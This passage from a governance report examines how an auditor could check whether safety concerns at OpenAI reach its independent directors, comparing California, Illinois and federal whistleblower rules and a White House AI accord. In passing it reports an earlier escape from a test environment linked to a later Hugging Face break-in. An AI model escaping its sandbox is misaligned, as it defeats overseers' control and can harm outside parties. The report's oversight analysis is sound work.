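Sampling can't find a concern that nobody recorded. An auditor could have read every entry in a perfectly kept log and still given OpenAI a clean result, because most of the events in dispute would have been missing from it. Nobody seems to have complained about ChatGPT's launch before it happened, Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email, and the Superalignment team made its complaints as budget requests.

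The auditor must also start from events that are known to have happened, such as releases, security breaches, tests with partners, resignations by senior safety staff, and public promises with a number in them, like the pledge of 20 percent of computing power. For each one, the auditor finds out who at the company knew first, then follows the messages until they reach a director or stop.

An auditor could begin with the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI has not published when the Safety and Security Committee learned of the earlier escape from a test environment. The auditor would ask the internal team that had noticed the escape by 26 May 2026 for its first message about it, then ask each recipient for theirs, and so on along the chain. The last person to hear of it may have had an innocent reason for not passing it on, such as believing a colleague already had. OpenAI could fix that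 by making one named person responsible for telling the directors.

An auditor would need to interview people who resigned as well as review documents. Leike could say whether he ever told an independent director about his team's shortage of chips. OpenAI's files might not show this if he used the telephone or a private email address.

The auditor could also send a fictitious concern through the Integrity Line, tell only the committee's chair about it, and measure how long it takes to arrive. This would reveal a slow or broken route before a real concern got lost. The test would provide little evidence about whether managers suppress concerns, because a fictitious one would not embarrass anyone.

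### What California and Illinois require

SB 53 requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The requirement covers companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the "disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors.

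The duty to share does not apply to an officer or director whom the employee has accused. As written, this exception doesn't forbid the company from telling the accused person, so an auditor should check whether that person saw the complaint.

These reports to directors are mandatory, but OpenAI's published policy says only that Compliance "may" send a safety concern to the committee. OpenAI may be meeting the legal duty through a procedure it hasn't published. The auditor could find out by asking for each quarter's report to the directors and comparing it with the log.

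The California rule is narrower than it first appears:

- It gives the anonymous process only to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which leaves out most researchers and engineers.
- The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees can also report a breach of the law's safety rules.
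- The directors must receive what comes through the anonymous process, but not what employees tell executives by email or in meetings.
- A quarterly report can be too slow. A warning sent on 26 May 2026 could lawfully have reached the directors after the July attack on Hugging Face.

California's general whistleblower statute gives other employees some protection too, since it already covered reports of lawbreaking. A large developer must now follow its own published safety framework, so an employee who reports that it skipped a review the framework requires is reporting a breach of the law.

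Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. From 1 January 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the rules on safety frameworks. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, and New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

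The Illinois and California laws have almost identical requirements for quarterly reports to directors, though the law firm presents Illinois's as an advance on California's. Both laws require the company to share the disclosures themselves, though the firm calls the reports summaries. This matters to an auditor because a summary lets someone at the company decide what to leave out.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly audit, but the audit covers only the Act's section on frameworks. The anonymous reporting process is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether anyone's concern reached a director. The Act also doesn't list failure to run that process among the violations that carry a fine, and it gives employees no right of their own to sue over a violation, whereas California lets them go to court.

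A company could close much of this gap itself, because its framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that put it into effect, and the company must then follow the framework. If OpenAI wrote into its framework that the committee receives all DSB decisions within a week, the Illinois auditor would have to check whether the committee had received them on time.

### The federal bill and the White House accord

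Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from speaking up.

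In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of both houses in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of the bill's six Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change need not hurt its chances.

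The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation for reporting breaches of federal law, dangers to the public, or security weaknesses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology. It would not require companies to pass concerns to their boards. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object that it covers reports of dangers only if the company also failed "to appropriately respond". An employer could cite almost any response, however feeble, as a defence.

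By their description, the bill protects internal reports to a supervisor or to another employee with authority to investigate. An independent director is neither, so an employee who wrote to one might have less protection than an employee who wrote to a manager. Employees worried about management would need the opposite. California protects reports to "a person with authority over the covered employee", which a court might or might not read to include a director.

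On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too. An independent board committee will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

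The reports to directors are the accord's best feature, because managers would no longer be the directors' only source of information. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and its four commitments include nothing for an individual employee with a concern. OpenAI already had an independent committee that received safety briefings, so how much the accord would change there depends on whether the auditors report to the committee directly or through management.

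### Which OpenAI cases the rules would have caught

As written, the state laws would have caught nothing in 2022, when OpenAI's leaders were discussing a revenue target of $100 million. A more useful question is what each measure could have caught if it had applied to OpenAI throughout.

| Measure | Cases it could have caught | What that would have depended on |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The reported Q* letter, Aschenbrenner's memo, the 2026 warnings about monitoring | The senders holding a covered job, using the anonymous process and describing a catastrophic risk |
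| Illinois's yearly audit | The India test, the two missing GPT-4 approvals, weak protection of model weights | OpenAI's framework including the DSB's reviews; weight security is covered anyway |
| Federal bill | OpenAI's treatment of Aschenbrenner | A court accepting a director as a protected recipient |
| White House accord | Labenz's findings about GPT-4's controls, the 2026 warnings about monitoring | OpenAI keeping a voluntary promise, and its evaluators reporting to the directors |

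The directors would not have learned through any of them about ChatGPT's launch, the ownership of the Startup Fund or the Superalignment team's shortage of chips. The fund concerned Altman's interests, and the other two involved no obvious catastrophic risk or broken rule. Only a standing request from the board would have covered these matters.

The Illinois audit would also have missed the GPT-4 Turbo episode. Murati sent the model to the DSB, so an auditor comparing releases with reviews would have found no discrepancy. The false statement she described was about legal advice and did not appear in the review records. To learn of the statement, the auditor would have had to ask her in private whether anyone had ever told her that a review was unnecessary.

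Altman's reported statement about the GPT-4 enhancements is a closer case. California prohibits developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It is unclear whether this covers what a chief executive tells his own directors. Even if it does, the state would have to learn of the statement, which only the directors heard.

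The federal bill covers Aschenbrenner's case better than California's law does, because he was warning about theft by foreign actors. Illinois's auditor could have tested the substance of his memo, since a company's framework must cover how it secures unreleased model weights.

Labenz would still have little protection. He was an unpaid tester. The California and Illinois rules cover employees, and the federal bill would add only former employees and contractors. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a company's systems or safety information under a written agreement, which would include outside testers who had signed one.

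### Confidentiality, cost and the choice of auditor

OpenAI could reasonably object that an auditor would see trade secrets, personnel files and legal advice. To protect trade secrets, the Illinois General Assembly let companies require auditors to read documents on site, limit their notes and copies, and keep what they learn confidential. Those limits suit an audit of escalation fairly well, because most of the tests compare dates, recipients and two versions of a text. For example, an auditor could report that a warning about model weights took nine weeks to reach a director without revealing how the company stores them. If the auditor can't keep copies, the company should have to preserve everything the auditor read in case somebody disputes a finding.

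Legal advice, such as Kwon's on GPT-4 Turbo, is harder to audit because of privilege. The independent directors could have their own lawyer compare the advice with what managers said about it, and tell the auditor only that the comparison was made.

Employees have a stronger claim to confidentiality than the company does, because they trusted the hotline and not an outside firm. The auditor can use copies without names for most tests. The review of dismissals needs names, so the company should tell employees in advance that an auditor may see their names, and let anonymous senders stay anonymous.

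There seems to be no public figure for the cost of such an audit. A rough guess is 46 working days: half a day for each of 22 concerns, three days for each of ten known events, and half a day for each of ten directors. The dismissal files would add more. That is a small expense for a company with over $500 million in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois law, which requires a broader audit. Their approval is weaker evidence that smaller rivals could afford one, because a fixed cost is a heavier burden for them.

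The larger burden may be on the directors' time. If auditors count lost concerns, Compliance will be tempted to forward everything, and four committee members reading hundreds of reports could easily overlook the one that matters. The audit should therefore count only lost concerns of the kinds the board asked to see, and check that the most serious concerns reached the directors first.

The objection about who chooses the auditor is harder to answer. In Illinois the developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but a firm that hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. The Act doesn't limit how many years the same firm can serve.

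The independent committee should choose the auditor, set the questions and be the only body able to end the contract. This alone would not be enough, because two independent directors chose WilmerHale and the public still got only the client's summary of its work. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report and the company to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. An audit of escalation should follow the same rule. The auditor should also see the redactions before publication and be free to object to them publicly.

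The auditor's staff also need a safe way to report problems. Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers at independent evaluation organisations might see a laboratory reporting its results selectively, but the federal bill would not protect them because they don't work for the laboratory. Until the law changes, the audit contract could give each of them the right to write directly to the committee's chair and to a regulator, and bar the company from ending the audit because one of them used that right.
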